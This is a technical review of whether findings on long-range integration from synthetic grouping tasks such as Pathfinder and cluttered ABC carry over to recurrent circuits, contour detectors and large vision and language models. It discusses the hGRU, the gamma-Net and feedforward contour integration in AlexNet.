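# Do findings about long-range integration on synthetic grouping tasks hold in large vision and language models?

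## The synthetic grouping tasks and what transfer means

Perceptual grouping means working out which parts of an image belong together, such as two edges of one cup or the dashes of one road marking. The parts are often far apart, so a neural network that groups them has to combine information from positions too distant for one local operation to cover. Researchers call this long-range integration. It is hard to study in photographs, because a network can often get the right answer from colour, texture or the familiar look of a cup instead. Researchers therefore train networks on artificial images in which the answer depends on how distant marks relate. They then look for the layers and connections in the networks that relate those marks, which is called localisation.

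Results on dashed curves matter to most people, though, only if they also hold in large models trained on photographs and text. Whether they do depends a good deal on which result we mean.

### What a Pathfinder image contains

Linsley, Kim and colleagues based Pathfinder, the best-known of these tasks, on a psychology experiment about how people trace curves (*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, 2018). Each 150-by-150-pixel image shows two long dashed curves, many shorter distractor curves and two circles, all in white on black. The network must report whether one curve joins the circles. The answer is "yes" if the circles sit at the two ends of the same long curve and "no" if each long curve has a circle at one end.

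The main setting in the program that draws the images is curve length. The long curves have 6, 9 or 14 dashes, with a million images for each length. Distractors have a third as many dashes as the long curves, and every image has 150 dashes in total. An image with 6-dash curves therefore has 69 distractors of two dashes each, while one with 14-dash curves has about 26 distractors of four or five. Because lengthening the curves also makes the distractors fewer and longer, the change in distractors may contribute to any drop in accuracy with length.

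Another setting fixes the gap between neighbouring dashes, and a continuity setting *c* limits how sharply a curve can bend. The probability that the next dash turns by an angle Δθ is proportional to max(cos(*c*Δθ), 0), so *c* = 1 allows turns of up to 90 degrees and *c* = 2 only up to 45. Loxley and Bettencourt (2011), in *Visually-salient contour detection using a V1 neural model with horizontal connections*, cite experiments in which line segments stood out less to human viewers as a contour when they were farther apart or turned away from each other.

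A network can't get the answer from any small region of the image. A window around either circle contains a circle at the end of a dashed curve, whichever answer is right. A window further along contains dashes that run out of the frame on both sides, again in both kinds of image. Counting ends does not help either, since every image has two long curves that together have two circled ends and two free ends. If the long curves could start anywhere, widely separated circles would usually mean "no", so Linsley and colleagues' program starts both curves at opposite points of an invisible circle, which keeps them close. The network therefore has to use the chain of links between one circle and the other.

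*Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping* (Kim, Linsley and colleagues, 2019) introduces a companion task, cluttered ABC (cABC), in which a network must decide whether two dots lie on the same letter when letters overlap. The letters are warped and coarsely pixelated, which makes their local strokes unreliable, so the network has to rely on the known shapes of whole letters.

### Network parts, and tools for looking inside

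A convolution slides one small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid at each position, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the image. The outputs of a second convolution applied to the first depend on a somewhat larger neighbourhood, which keeps growing with each further layer. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it.

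Recurrence means applying the same weights repeatedly, with each round's output feeding into the next, so the network gets more steps of computation without more layers. A horizontal connection is a recurrent connection between units in the same layer that respond to different image positions. Linsley and colleagues introduced both Pathfinder and a recurrent network built on such connections.

Most current large models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for translating text. A transformer works on a list of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words. In a vision transformer each token is a patch, a small square cut from the image. Tokens exchange information through attention heads. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with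 all the keys, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and *d* is the length of a key. No term in the formula stands for distance. A head can draw on the far corner of an image as easily as on the patch next door. (Information about position enters separately, as part of the token vectors.)

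A probe, a common tool for localisation, is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, for instance to test whether the activations of two patches reveal that both lie on one curve. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The experimenter removes the component's output, or replaces it with an average, and measures what gets worse. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used both methods on the Llama 3.1 language models. They skipped single layers and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. They also replaced one token's activation with an average over many examples, to find the layer after which the model no longer needed that token. But ablation can push a network into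 states that never occur in normal operation, and the damage it causes in those states may reveal little about what the component normally does.

Activation patching (no relation to image patches) is more targeted. Researchers run the network on a Pathfinder image with an intact curve and on a copy with one dash missing. They then rerun it on the broken curve, replacing a single activation with the one from the intact curve's run. If the answer changes to "connected", that activation carried the deciding information at that layer and position.

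### Three manners of integration

Suppose a network does solve Pathfinder. There are at least three ways it could be combining the distant marks.

One is serial spread, in which a label starts at one circle and passes from each dash to the next, and the answer is "yes" if it reaches the other circle. People seem to trace curves roughly like this. In an experiment by Jolicoeur and colleagues, which *Cognitive programs* summarises, people judged whether two Xs lay on the same curve. Their responses slowed as the distance along the curve grew, corresponding to a tracing speed of about 40 degrees of visual angle per second. The Xs were 2.2 to 8.8 degrees apart, so at that speed the farthest pairs took about a sixth of a second longer than the nearest.

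Recordings from monkeys fit this picture. Neurons that respond to the traced curve fire more, and those that respond to parts further along it do so later, according to Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*. Tracing speeds up when the curves lie far apart. Mollard and colleagues favour the explanation that the label then travels through brain areas with larger receptive fields, where each step covers more distance. They built a recurrent network with four spatial scales that learned to behave this way, and after training on short curves it could trace longer ones.

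A stack of convolutions without recurrence would most naturally handle a long curve through growing receptive fields, without passing a label along it. Units in successive layers cover larger regions until some unit covers the whole curve. Recognising that the curve is unbroken is much harder than covering it. The number of shapes a Pathfinder curve can take grows exponentially with the number of dashes, and a unit that responds to connected curves has to handle all of them. Linsley and colleagues describe the result as a tendency towards brute force.

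Attention allows direct lookup, fetching information from another position in one operation, whatever the distance. Vaswani and colleagues compared the longest path a signal must take between two positions in a sequence of length *n*. In a recurrent network that reads the sequence in order, the path grows in proportion to *n*. In stacked convolutions of width *k*, it grows as *n*/*k*, or as the logarithm of *n* if the filters spread out from layer to layer. With attention, the path length stays constant as *n* grows.

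An attention head can only fetch information from a position that its query can pick out. In Pathfinder, a head at one circle can find the other in a single step because circles are easy to recognise, but this doesn't establish whether a curve joins them. For that, an earlier computation must have given the dashes of each curve a common mark.

Attention can do that part quickly too, though it takes more than one step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can use repeated doubling to decide whether two points in a network of links are connected. At the start, *B*₀(*i*, *j*) is true if *i* and *j* are the same point or share a link. In each round, *B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) becomes true if *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are both true for some point *k*. After *l* rounds, *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) is true if a path of up to 2ˡ links connects *i* and *j*.

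It probably can't be done much faster in general. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves, assuming an unproven conjecture about parallel computation, that the number of layers must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the longest distance in the graph, provided the transformer is not too wide. The hard case in the proof is telling one large ring from two rings of half the size. Every neighbourhood is identical in the two cases, so the problem is closely related to Pathfinder.

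Neither proof shows how a trained network handles 14 dashes. The lower bound describes growth over ever larger graphs, so a shallow network could still handle short curves if it has stored enough patterns. The doubling construction uses hand-chosen weights that training may never find. Training results on a different task, keeping a running product of permutations, are somewhat encouraging. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of various depths on this task and found that the sequence length the models could handle doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers.

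Now the counting. Take a curve of 14 dashes, which has 13 links, and suppose a local operation can link only adjacent dashes.

- Serial spread from one circle takes 13 steps. If labels set out from both circles at once, they meet on the seventh.
- With growing receptive fields, a unit centred on dash 7 gains one dash on each side per layer and takes in dash 14 at the seventh layer. If the reach of each layer is double that of the layer before, three layers are enough, since 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.
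- Direct lookup takes one step to fetch something from the far circle. Establishing that the circles are connected takes four rounds of doubling, because three rounds cover only 8 links and four cover 16.

The same arithmetic for all three Pathfinder lengths gives:

| Manner | 6 dashes | 9 dashes | 14 dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial spread from one end | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Receptive fields, equal reach per layer | 3 | 4 | 7 |
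| Receptive fields, doubling reach | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention, fetching from a known position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention, establishing connection by doubling | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Real filters may span several dashes, so the growth along each row is more informative than the absolute numbers. Serial spread needs more than twice as many steps for the longest curves as for the shortest, while doubling needs four rounds instead of three, an increase an experimenter could easily miss. Coiled curves distinguish the mechanisms better. If a curve winds back on itself so that its ends nearly touch, serial spread with fixed-size steps still needs a step for every link, but the receptive field only has to cover the small area the coil occupies.

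### Competence, place and manner

The claim that a Pathfinder result transfers to a large model can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is about competence. If a type of network fails on long Pathfinder curves, a model of the same type trained on photographs should also fail to group distant parts of photographed objects. The model's behaviour alone is enough to test this. An experimenter can mark two points on a photograph and ask whether they belong to the same object, varying the distance between them and using images where colour and texture don't reveal the answer. A high Pathfinder score after training on Pathfinder would not test the claim, because it only shows that the network can learn Pathfinder.

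A claim about place concerns where in the network integration happens. If attention heads in the middle layers of a small network join up the dashes, then similar heads in the middle of a large model should join up the outlines of objects. To support this, researchers have to find those heads and ablate them. This should damage grouping at a distance and leave grouping of adjacent parts mostly intact, and ablating the same number of other heads should do much less harm. A probe that succeeds at the predicted layer is only partial evidence, because the model might not use the information the probe detects.

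Manner, the procedure by which integration happens, is the hardest to establish. Step counts help here. If a label spreads serially along a curve, longer curves should need more rounds or later layers, the label should be detectable partway along the curve at intermediate steps, and an intervention in the middle should stop the label from reaching the rest. Csordás and colleagues ran a similar test on text, reasoning that if a language model solves the steps of a question one after another, questions with more steps should use later layers. They found no sign of this in Llama 3.1. The result is evidence against one procedure in one family of models, and doesn't show whether the models can answer the questions.

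Claims about where in a network something happens are hard to compare across models because networks have different numbers of layers. Layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer network but near the start of an 80-layer one. Researchers therefore compare layers by relative depth, the fraction of the way through the network. Decent evidence supports this approach in language models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, took 24 models and recorded, for each layer, which of 2,048 texts produced similar activations. Between any two models, the layers that matched best tended to be at similar relative depths. Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern by training linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one.

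The match is loose, though. In one example from Wolfram and Schein, layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 31% of the way through) and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (about 48%) agreed on 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours of a text. A Pathfinder result that places integration "at 40% of depth" should therefore be treated as uncertain by at least that gap when applied to another model. Applying it also assumes that layers that are similar overall perform the same particular computation, and they may not.

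Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that two models solve a task the same way. Linsley and colleagues got near-perfect scores on all three Pathfinder lengths from both a single recurrent layer and a 152-layer ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrence that had nearly a thousand times as many parameters. Networks designed to label every pixel of an image did about as well. The ResNet may have stored many curve shapes, or it may have imitated the recurrent layer, using one of its layers for each recurrent step, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

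Changing a network can show how it solves a task when its accuracy alone does not. Kim and colleagues used a network with horizontal connections and top-down connections, which run from later layers back to earlier ones. It solved both Pathfinder and cABC at every level of difficulty, so its accuracy didn't show what each kind of connection contributed. To find out, they trained versions with one kind missing. The version without horizontal connections struggled on Pathfinder, and the version without top-down connections struggled on cABC.

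## Recurrent circuits built for Pathfinder and reused on photographs

Linsley and colleagues called their single recurrent layer the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU). They adapted it from a model of visual cortex that Mély and colleagues had tuned by hand to reproduce visual illusions, but trained its weights on images. By 2020, members of the same group had put versions of this circuit into networks for photographs, so we can study one mechanism on both dashed curves and natural images.

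### One update of the hGRU

A first layer compares the image with 25 small filters. At the start of training, 24 of them respond to edges at 12 orientations and one responds to spots. The squared filter outputs form the input *X*, which holds 25 numbers for every position. A dash tilted at 30 degrees gives a high number in the 30-degree channel at its position.

*X* stays fixed while the network repeatedly updates a state *H* of the same size. A single kernel *W*, spanning 15 by 15 positions, contains the horizontal connections. It has one weight for each offset in that square and each ordered pair of the 25 channels, for a total of 15 × 15 × 25 × 25 = 140,625 weights. Linsley and colleagues required the weight from channel *a* to channel *b* to equal the weight from *b* to *a*, so training sets only about 73,000 of them.

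Each update has two stages. The first suppresses activity:

*G* = σ(*U* ∗ *H* + *b*)

*C* = *W* ∗ (*G* ⊙ *H*)

*S* = tanh(*X* − *C*(α*H* + μ))

Here ∗ means convolution, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and σ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The gate *G* scales down some channels of the old state before *C* adds up the influence of neighbouring units. The network then subtracts that influence from the input in two terms. The μ*C* term doesn't depend on the unit's own activity, while the α*HC* term grows with it.

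In the second stage, neighbours reinforce what is left:

*G*′ = σ(*U*′ ∗ *S* + *b*′)

*C*′ = *W* ∗ *S*

*K* = tanh(κ*S* + β*C*′ + ω*SC*′)

new *H* = η((1 − *G*′)*H* + *G*′*K*)

The product *SC*′ is large only where a unit is active and its neighbours support it, as with a dash that lines up with the dashes on either side. The second gate, *G*′, sets how much of the old state the candidate *K* replaces. The scale η, learned separately for each update, keeps the values from growing out of control.

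In a made-up example, a unit has *X* = 0.8 and *H* = 0.2, μ and *G*′ are 0.5, all the other scaling factors are 1, and the first stage collects *C* = 0.6. Then *S* = tanh(0.8 − 0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.36. If aligned neighbours contribute *C*′ = 0.5, the candidate is tanh(0.36 + 0.5 + 0.18), about 0.78, and the state rises from 0.2 to 0.49. Without aligned neighbours, *C*′ is 0 and the state only reaches 0.27. Over several updates, differences like this can separate a long curve from scattered dashes.

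The equations don't require the first stage to suppress or the second to excite, because *W* can contain negative weights. A version that did require this, with separate kernels for the two stages, also solved Pathfinder.

After the last update, the network turns the state into two maps, one per answer, and takes the highest value in each. A linear classifier then computes the answer from those two numbers. This readout never compares one position with another, so the recurrent layer must relate the two circles.

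### What longer curves required

The hGRU that scored near-perfectly on all three curve lengths made eight updates per image. Linsley and colleagues also trained versions with four and six updates. Four updates were enough for curves of 6 dashes, six for curves of 9 and eight for curves of 14. Because they tested only these three settings, the true minimum is four or fewer for the shortest curves, five or six for the middle length and seven or eight for the longest. If each update doubled the length of curve grouped, the longest curves would have needed only one more update than the shortest, so the increase looks more like serial spread.

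Part of it comes from the design, though. *W* reaches seven pixels in each direction and each update applies it twice, so information travels at most 14 pixels per update, whatever the network learns. A receptive field that widened evenly in all directions would also need more updates for longer curves. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that a label follows the curve. They gave a network with horizontal connections images containing only one circle and plotted where its state changed at each step. The network gradually added segments of the marked curve while suppressing the clutter.

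For comparison, Linsley and colleagues replaced the hGRU with ordinary convolutional layers and kept the first layer and the readout. Five designs at depths of one, three and five layers gave 15 feedforward networks, meaning networks without recurrence. The one-layer networks did best on 6 dashes and scored no better than chance (50%) on 9 and 14. Three layers were enough for 9 dashes unless the filters were small. The hardest curves separated the networks most clearly:

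| Network | Parameters (hGRU = 1) | Result on 14 dashes |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU, eight updates | 1 | Near-perfect |
| One convolutional layer | 1 to 10 | Chance |
| Three convolutional layers | 1 to 10 | Little better than one layer |
| Five convolutional layers | 1 to 10 | Close to solved, with the largest filters only |
| U-Net cut to a fifth of its size | about 70 | Solved |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | Solved |
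| U-Net | over 350 | Solved |
| SegNet | 400 | Solved |
| ResNet-152 | nearly 1,000 | Solved |

The fully convolutional network, the U-Net and SegNet are designs for labelling every pixel of an image. A U-Net with a fifth of the original parameters still solved the task, so the gap is smaller than the last row suggests. ResNet-152, however, failed on 14 dashes when cut to half its size. Parameter counts also understate the hGRU's computation, since it uses the same weights eight times.

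One of the five convolutional designs included a non-local operation, which is closely related to attention, but it didn't visibly change the pattern of results. We'd expect this if direct lookup can't establish a connection by itself.

Which feedforward networks fail also depends on how researchers train them. In 2018 the 50-layer ResNet did not solve the Pathfinder challenge after four passes through 900,000 images. Kim and colleagues later trained one that did, using only 54,000 images, up to 48 passes and a search over learning rates. The U-Net, by contrast, solved the longest curves with the large training set but struggled with the small one. A Pathfinder failure therefore reflects both the network and its training, so it is risky to predict from such a failure that a whole type of network will fail on photographs.

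### The connections that letters require

Kim and colleagues' full network has a lower layer with 15-by-15 horizontal kernels, a path up to a coarser layer, and a path back down. For the horizontal-only version, they cut both paths, so the answer depended entirely on activity spreading within the lower layer. For the top-down version, they shrank the horizontal kernel to a single position, so distant parts of the image could interact only through the higher layers.

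The horizontal version had trouble with even the easiest overlapping letters of cABC, whereas the top-down version fell behind on Pathfinder only as curves got longer. Kim and colleagues then trained both versions on the hardest images of each task to mark every pixel of the curve or letter that had a single dot on it. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that belong to the target with the share of the target's pixels that were marked. They counted a score of 0.6 or lower as a failure.

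| Connections | Pathfinder | cABC |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal only | 0.79 | 0.6 or less |
| Top-down only | 0.6 or less | 0.83 |

Using two standard recurrent units instead, the GRU and the LSTM, lowered the scores but kept the pattern. Horizontal networks built from them reached 0.72 and 0.69 on curves, and top-down networks reached 0.62 and 0.64 on letters. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the details of the hGRU family.

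The result depends on the overlap between letters. When Kim and colleagues kept the two letters apart, or drew them in different shades, every network they tested did well at every difficulty level. So the connections a network needs can change even when the question and the letters stay the same.

This is a problem for claims about where integration happens, even without photographs. In both tasks, the network answers the same question about two dots. Someone who studied these networks only on Pathfinder would conclude that integration happens between neighbours in a low layer, while someone who used only cABC would conclude that it runs through higher layers and back. Kim and colleagues describe the tasks as two extremes of a continuum of cues in nature, and a photograph of a cluttered table presumably contains plenty of both kinds.

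Kim and colleagues trained each reduced network from scratch, so the results show which connections are enough to learn each task. A full network with both kinds of connection might use them differently. Testing this would require ablating the horizontal and top-down connections of one trained network, on curves and letters in turn.

They did find signs that networks with similar accuracy solve the task differently. They collected judgements from 648 people under time pressure and measured how much of the image-to-image variation in people's accuracy each network's outputs could explain. On the longest Pathfinder curves, the horizontal network explained 72% of the explainable variation and the full network 62%. ResNet-152 explained 43% and ResNet-50 23%, although both had solved the task. The ranking held after a correction for differences in accuracy. Different images were hard for the ResNets,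 so it is unsafe to assume that a feedforward network that solves Pathfinder works like an hGRU.

### Contours in photographs

Linsley and colleagues ran the first test on photographs in their 2018 work, training an hGRU to detect contours in BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs on which people have drawn the outlines of objects. They compared its horizontal kernels with those learned on Pathfinder. In both cases, units reinforced others that lay in line with them and suppressed those at right angles, much like the connections anatomists find in visual cortex. The patterns learned from photographs were cleaner. They think this is because alignment alone is nearly enough to solve Pathfinder, whereas detecting natural contours requires richer local measurements.

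This is decent evidence that the two kinds of image lead to a similar linking rule. But both kernels came from the same circuit, and a rule for linking neighbours doesn't show how far the network carries a link across a photograph.

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020) then ran a larger test in *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection*. They started from VGG16, a feedforward network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, and added horizontal connections at four layers and top-down connections between those layers. The recurrent unit was a revised hGRU that keeps activity from going negative, so suppression and excitation stay separate. They called the result the γ-Net and ran it for eight steps.

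When trained on all 200 photographs and altered copies of them, the γ-Net reached an F1 of 0.802, compared with 0.806 for BDCN, the best feedforward detector, and 0.803 for human annotators. The recurrent connections therefore did not improve accuracy when training data were plentiful.

The recurrent circuits helped when training data were scarce. Without altered copies of the photographs, the γ-Net did as well with 10 photographs as BDCN did with 20, and as well with 20 as BDCN did with the full 200. Both networks started from VGG16 weights already trained on more than a million photographs, so the contour training was a small addition. γ-Nets also had an advantage without this pretraining. When they started from random weights and learned to find cell membranes in microscope images of brain tissue, they beat a U-Net whenever the training set was small and matched it on the full set.

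As a test of whether competence transfers, this result is mostly negative. Feedforward networks of moderate size fail on long Pathfinder curves, yet feedforward detectors match people at detecting contours in photographs. Linsley and colleagues opened their 2018 paper with this contrast. The likely reason for it is that contour detection only requires deciding whether each pixel lies on an object's boundary, so a network can score well without working out whether two distant pixels lie on the same boundary.

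The γ-Net seemed to use context from a wider area of the image. Its early outputs were coarse, and later steps removed edges that did not belong to an object's outline. For a photograph of a zebra, the stripes gradually faded from the output while the outline of the body stayed.

Linsley and colleagues linked this behaviour to a visual illusion. When people look at a patch of stripes inside a larger striped area, the surround changes the tilt they see. The centre seems to lean away from the surround when the two tilts are similar, and towards it when they differ more. To test for the illusion, the researchers froze the contour network, trained a small decoder to report the tilt of uniform stripes, and then showed the network stripes with a different surround. Unlike BDCN's, the γ-Net's tilt estimates shifted in the same pattern as people's.

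The researchers next trained the γ-Net until the fixed decoder's output matched the true tilt of the centre, which removed the illusion, but contour detection got worse. A control network given the same extra training on uniform stripes, which produce no illusion, scored significantly higher than the corrected network on the 200 test photographs (t(199) = 13.57, p < 0.001). The corrected network marked more surface edges and fewer object boundaries.

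The control makes it unlikely that any retraining on stripes would have done the same damage. The weights that produce the illusion apparently overlap with those that detect object boundaries. Contour detection also depends on something else, because a version with only wide horizontal connections showed the full illusion but detected contours less well than the complete γ-Net. The experiment helps explain how γ-Net works on photographs, but BDCN matched its accuracy without the illusion, which suggests that there is more than one way to do the task.

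### More steps, and whole objects

Recurrent circuits were efficient, but feedforward networks still dominated the large vision benchmarks. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) attributed this to the memory needed to train recurrent networks. The standard training method stores the network's state after every recurrent step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Only six recurrent steps of an hGRU fit on their 12-gigabyte graphics cards.

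An older method avoids this by letting the network run until its state stops changing. At that point *h*\* = *F*(*x*, *h*\*), where *F* is one update and *x* the input. The effect of the weights *w* on the final state is then

∂*h*\*/∂*w* = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ ∂*F*/∂*w*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *J* describes how each entry of the next state depends on each entry of the current one. Training needs only the final state, however many steps led to it.

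The hGRU failed under this method. On 14-dash curves, with the task changed to marking every pixel of the target curve, its best intersection over union (pixels in both the marked and true curves, divided by pixels in either) was 0.71. It reached 0.98 with standard training and six steps. A feedforward control with six layers instead of six repeated steps had three times the parameters and scored 0.78.

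The problem was that the hGRU never reached a stable state. After standard training, it traced the curve by step 6 but lost it by step 40. The researchers added a penalty that pushes the column sums of *J* below 0.9, which tends to shrink small differences between states at each step. With the penalty, the memory-saving method reached 0.95 using about half the memory of standard training.

It also allowed networks to run for many more steps. Networks with 80 steps scored above 0.90 on curves of 14, 20 and 25 dashes, while the other recurrent networks and the feedforward control did much worse on the longer curves. With 300 steps, an hGRU with 3 by 3 kernels did nearly as well on 14 dashes as the original with 15 by 15 kernels. Networks trained on 14 dashes with the penalty also did better on curves of 20 and 25 dashes than networks trained without it. We would expect this if the networks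 spread a label serially along the curve, because the rule for passing the label to the next dash doesn't depend on the curve's length.

Linsley and colleagues then applied the circuit to COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The task was panoptic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel either to an individual object, such as one person, or to a kind of background, such as grass. They started from Mask R-CNN, a standard feedforward system whose early stages propose a box around each object and whose final part, the mask head, predicts the object's shape inside the box. They replaced the mask head's four layers with an hGRU and kept the 50-layer ResNet beneath it.

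The score on this benchmark combines how well the network finds objects with how well it outlines them. The feedforward system scored 39.4. The best recurrent version, with 20 steps, scored 41.63 and had 783,552 fewer parameters. It also made fewer errors from relying on texture.

But a version with only two steps already scored 41.45, and going from two steps to 20 added only 0.18 points. Nearly all of the improvement came before a label could have spread very far. Long serial spread, which was decisive on 25-dash curves, barely affected the score on photographs, possibly because the earlier stages had already located each object and given the head a box to work in.

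Inside the boxes, the 20-step network filled in each object outwards from a starting area, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program, although nothing in the training objective required this. Linsley and colleagues ran an ordinary flood-fill procedure on the correct object shapes for comparison, and the two sequences of pictures looked alike. The design accounts for some of the resemblance, because information can only spread gradually with 3-by-3 kernels, but the network had to learn to stop at the edge of the object.

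This is the best evidence from these circuits that a way of integrating information carries over from Pathfinder to photographs. However, the transfer is within one architecture, in a component that the researchers added to do this integration.

### Recurrence in larger models since then

The hGRU circuit can be reused inside Mask R-CNN, but this is not direct evidence about ordinary ResNets or vision transformers, which have no horizontal connections. For those models, researchers would need to show that the layers pass a label along an object in a comparable way.

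Recent work on recurrence at scale seems to have gone in other directions than circuits like the hGRU, partly because such circuits are slow to train. In 2020, γ-Nets already took much longer to train than their feedforward rivals, because each step depends on the one before. *VisionGRU* (2024) kept the gated units but has them sweep across the image in both directions, so that each position gathers information from the regions before and after it. It beat several convolutional and attention-based networks in its tests on ImageNet classification. *Scaling Parallel Sequence Models to Foundation-Scale Vision Encoders* (2026) uses a similar line-by-line sweep and argues that such designs are unlikely to be practical at scale without code tailored to the graphics hardware. It adds that even with a fast sweep, a very large encoder needs further changes to the architecture and training.

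The closest recent relative of the hGRU may be the network in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026), whose layout is based on the wiring of the fly's visual system. It combines local recurrent convolutions, competition between neighbouring units and a gated update, and is trained on ImageNet. But its three stages use only one, two and two updates, with 3-by-3 convolutions, so it has little capacity for the long chains of steps that 14-dash curves required.

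Transformers can also be made recurrent by running the same block of layers repeatedly. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) compares standard vision transformers with versions that reuse a single block. On ImageNet, the single-block version reached 77.9% accuracy with 8.6 million parameters, while the standard model reached 78.9% with 86.6 million. For a larger pair, the accuracies were 80.5% and 80.8%. Training with more repetitions did not close the gap, but wider token vectors helped a lot. If the repetitions mainly spread labels across the image, we might expect more of them to help, although classifying a photograph may not require much spreading.

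These models were designed to be recurrent, but *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) studies ordinary trained vision transformers. It finds that, across different model sizes and training objectives, consecutive layers fall into a few groups with similar activations. It proposes that each group amounts to one block applied several times, and tests this by training a recurrent copy with a handful of reused blocks to reproduce the original's activations.

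That makes ordinary large models somewhat more like the hGRU, since both would be applying one operation repeatedly. In a transformer, however, that operation includes attention, which can reach any patch in a single pass. A block that runs five times could be passing a label along an outline or refining an estimate of what the picture shows, and either process could produce similar activations from layer to layer.

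## Contour integration in networks trained on photographs

The hGRU joins dashes through built-in horizontal connections. Most networks trained on photographs have no such connections, but they may have learned to join contours another way. Two studies from 2025 tested this, one with contours hidden in synthetic displays and the other with the broken outlines of everyday objects.

### Hidden contours and where they can be read out

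In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) worked mainly with AlexNet, a feedforward network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each of their displays contains 256 small striped patches, called Gabor elements, scattered over a 16-by-16 grid. In half of the displays, 12 of the elements line up along a path. The path advances in 32-pixel steps and turns left or right at each step by an angle β, give or take 10 degrees. The contour is nearly straight when β is low and becomes more jagged as β increases.

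Each display with a contour is paired with one without a contour. Both have 256 elements in the same positions, and they differ only in the orientations of the 12 contour elements, which are random in the display without a contour. A network therefore can't tell the two apart by spacing or density.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer to detect whether a display contained a contour, and tested it on 600 new displays. They did this for an untrained AlexNet, an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned versions, which they had trained further on 4,992 displays, adjusting all the weights up to the classifier. They also tested two newer networks trained on photographs, without fine-tuning them.

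| Network | Best accuracy at any layer (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, untrained | Below 60% |
| AlexNet, trained on photographs | 68% |
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 69% |
| Vision transformer, trained on photographs | 58% |
| AlexNet, trained on photographs, then fine-tuned | 94.3% |

In both trained versions of AlexNet, the later layers did best. After fine-tuning, a classifier on the second convolutional layer reached only 59.6%, while one on the pooling layer after the last convolution reached 91.5%. The researchers fine-tuned a separate network for each layer they read from, so these figures show how many layers AlexNet needs for the task, but not which layers of a single trained network perform it.

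The vision transformer's low score is also hard to interpret. Its classifier received only the class token, an extra token that the model uses to summarise the whole image, while AlexNet's classifier received a layer's entire output. The patch tokens may have contained information about alignment that never reached the class token.

### What this means for recurrence

Vision scientists have long argued that contour integration requires lateral connections or feedback, because the number of possible contours is huge. One feedforward network that succeeds at the task is enough to refute this claim, provided that it really uses the contour.

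Doshi and colleagues computed which pixels contributed most to the answer "contour present". In the network read out at the pooling layer, these pixels lay mainly along the path, and the same elements contributed less when they were misaligned. They also shifted each contour element sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels, keeping its orientation and roughly its distance from its neighbours. Accuracy fell steadily and was close to chance at 8 pixels, so the network was not just detecting nearby elements with similar orientations.

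To find out what made success possible, the researchers built four "PinholeNets", which have as many layers and channels as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. Units in the fifth convolutional block cover squares 195 pixels wide in AlexNet and 11, 17, 31 or 33 pixels wide in the PinholeNets. After fine-tuning from that block, the PinholeNets detected contours with 52%, 57%, 62% and 71% accuracy, compared with 89% for AlexNet. AlexNet was also slightly better at recognising objects, so they trained another copy of it for half the usual time, which brought its ImageNet accuracy down to the PinholeNets' level. This copy still detected contours with 89% accuracy.

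Doshi and colleagues conclude that the gradual growth of receptive fields from layer to layer lets the network join local pieces into a whole contour. But a network might do nearly as well with a simpler strategy: it could count the pairs of neighbouring elements that line up, without connecting those pairs to each other.

A network could detect most nearly straight contours by counting aligned pairs of neighbouring elements. A 16-by-16 grid has 930 neighbouring pairs, including diagonal ones. A pair is aligned if both elements point within 10 degrees of the line between them. A randomly oriented element does so one time in nine, so both do one time in 81, and a display without a contour has about 11 or 12 aligned pairs by chance. A nearly straight contour of 12 elements adds up to 11 more. The chance count varies by only three or four from display to display, so a network that reported a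 contour whenever there were more than about 17 aligned pairs would be right roughly nine times in ten.

None of the controls rules this out. Moving elements off the path breaks the alignment of pairs as well as of the whole contour. PinholeNet's largest receptive field, 33 pixels, spans only the distance between the centres of adjacent elements, so it can barely take in a pair. AlexNet's covers about six elements in a row, and the researchers tested no sizes in between. A better control would scatter the same number of aligned pairs around the display, so that only a network that links pairs into a chain could find the contour.

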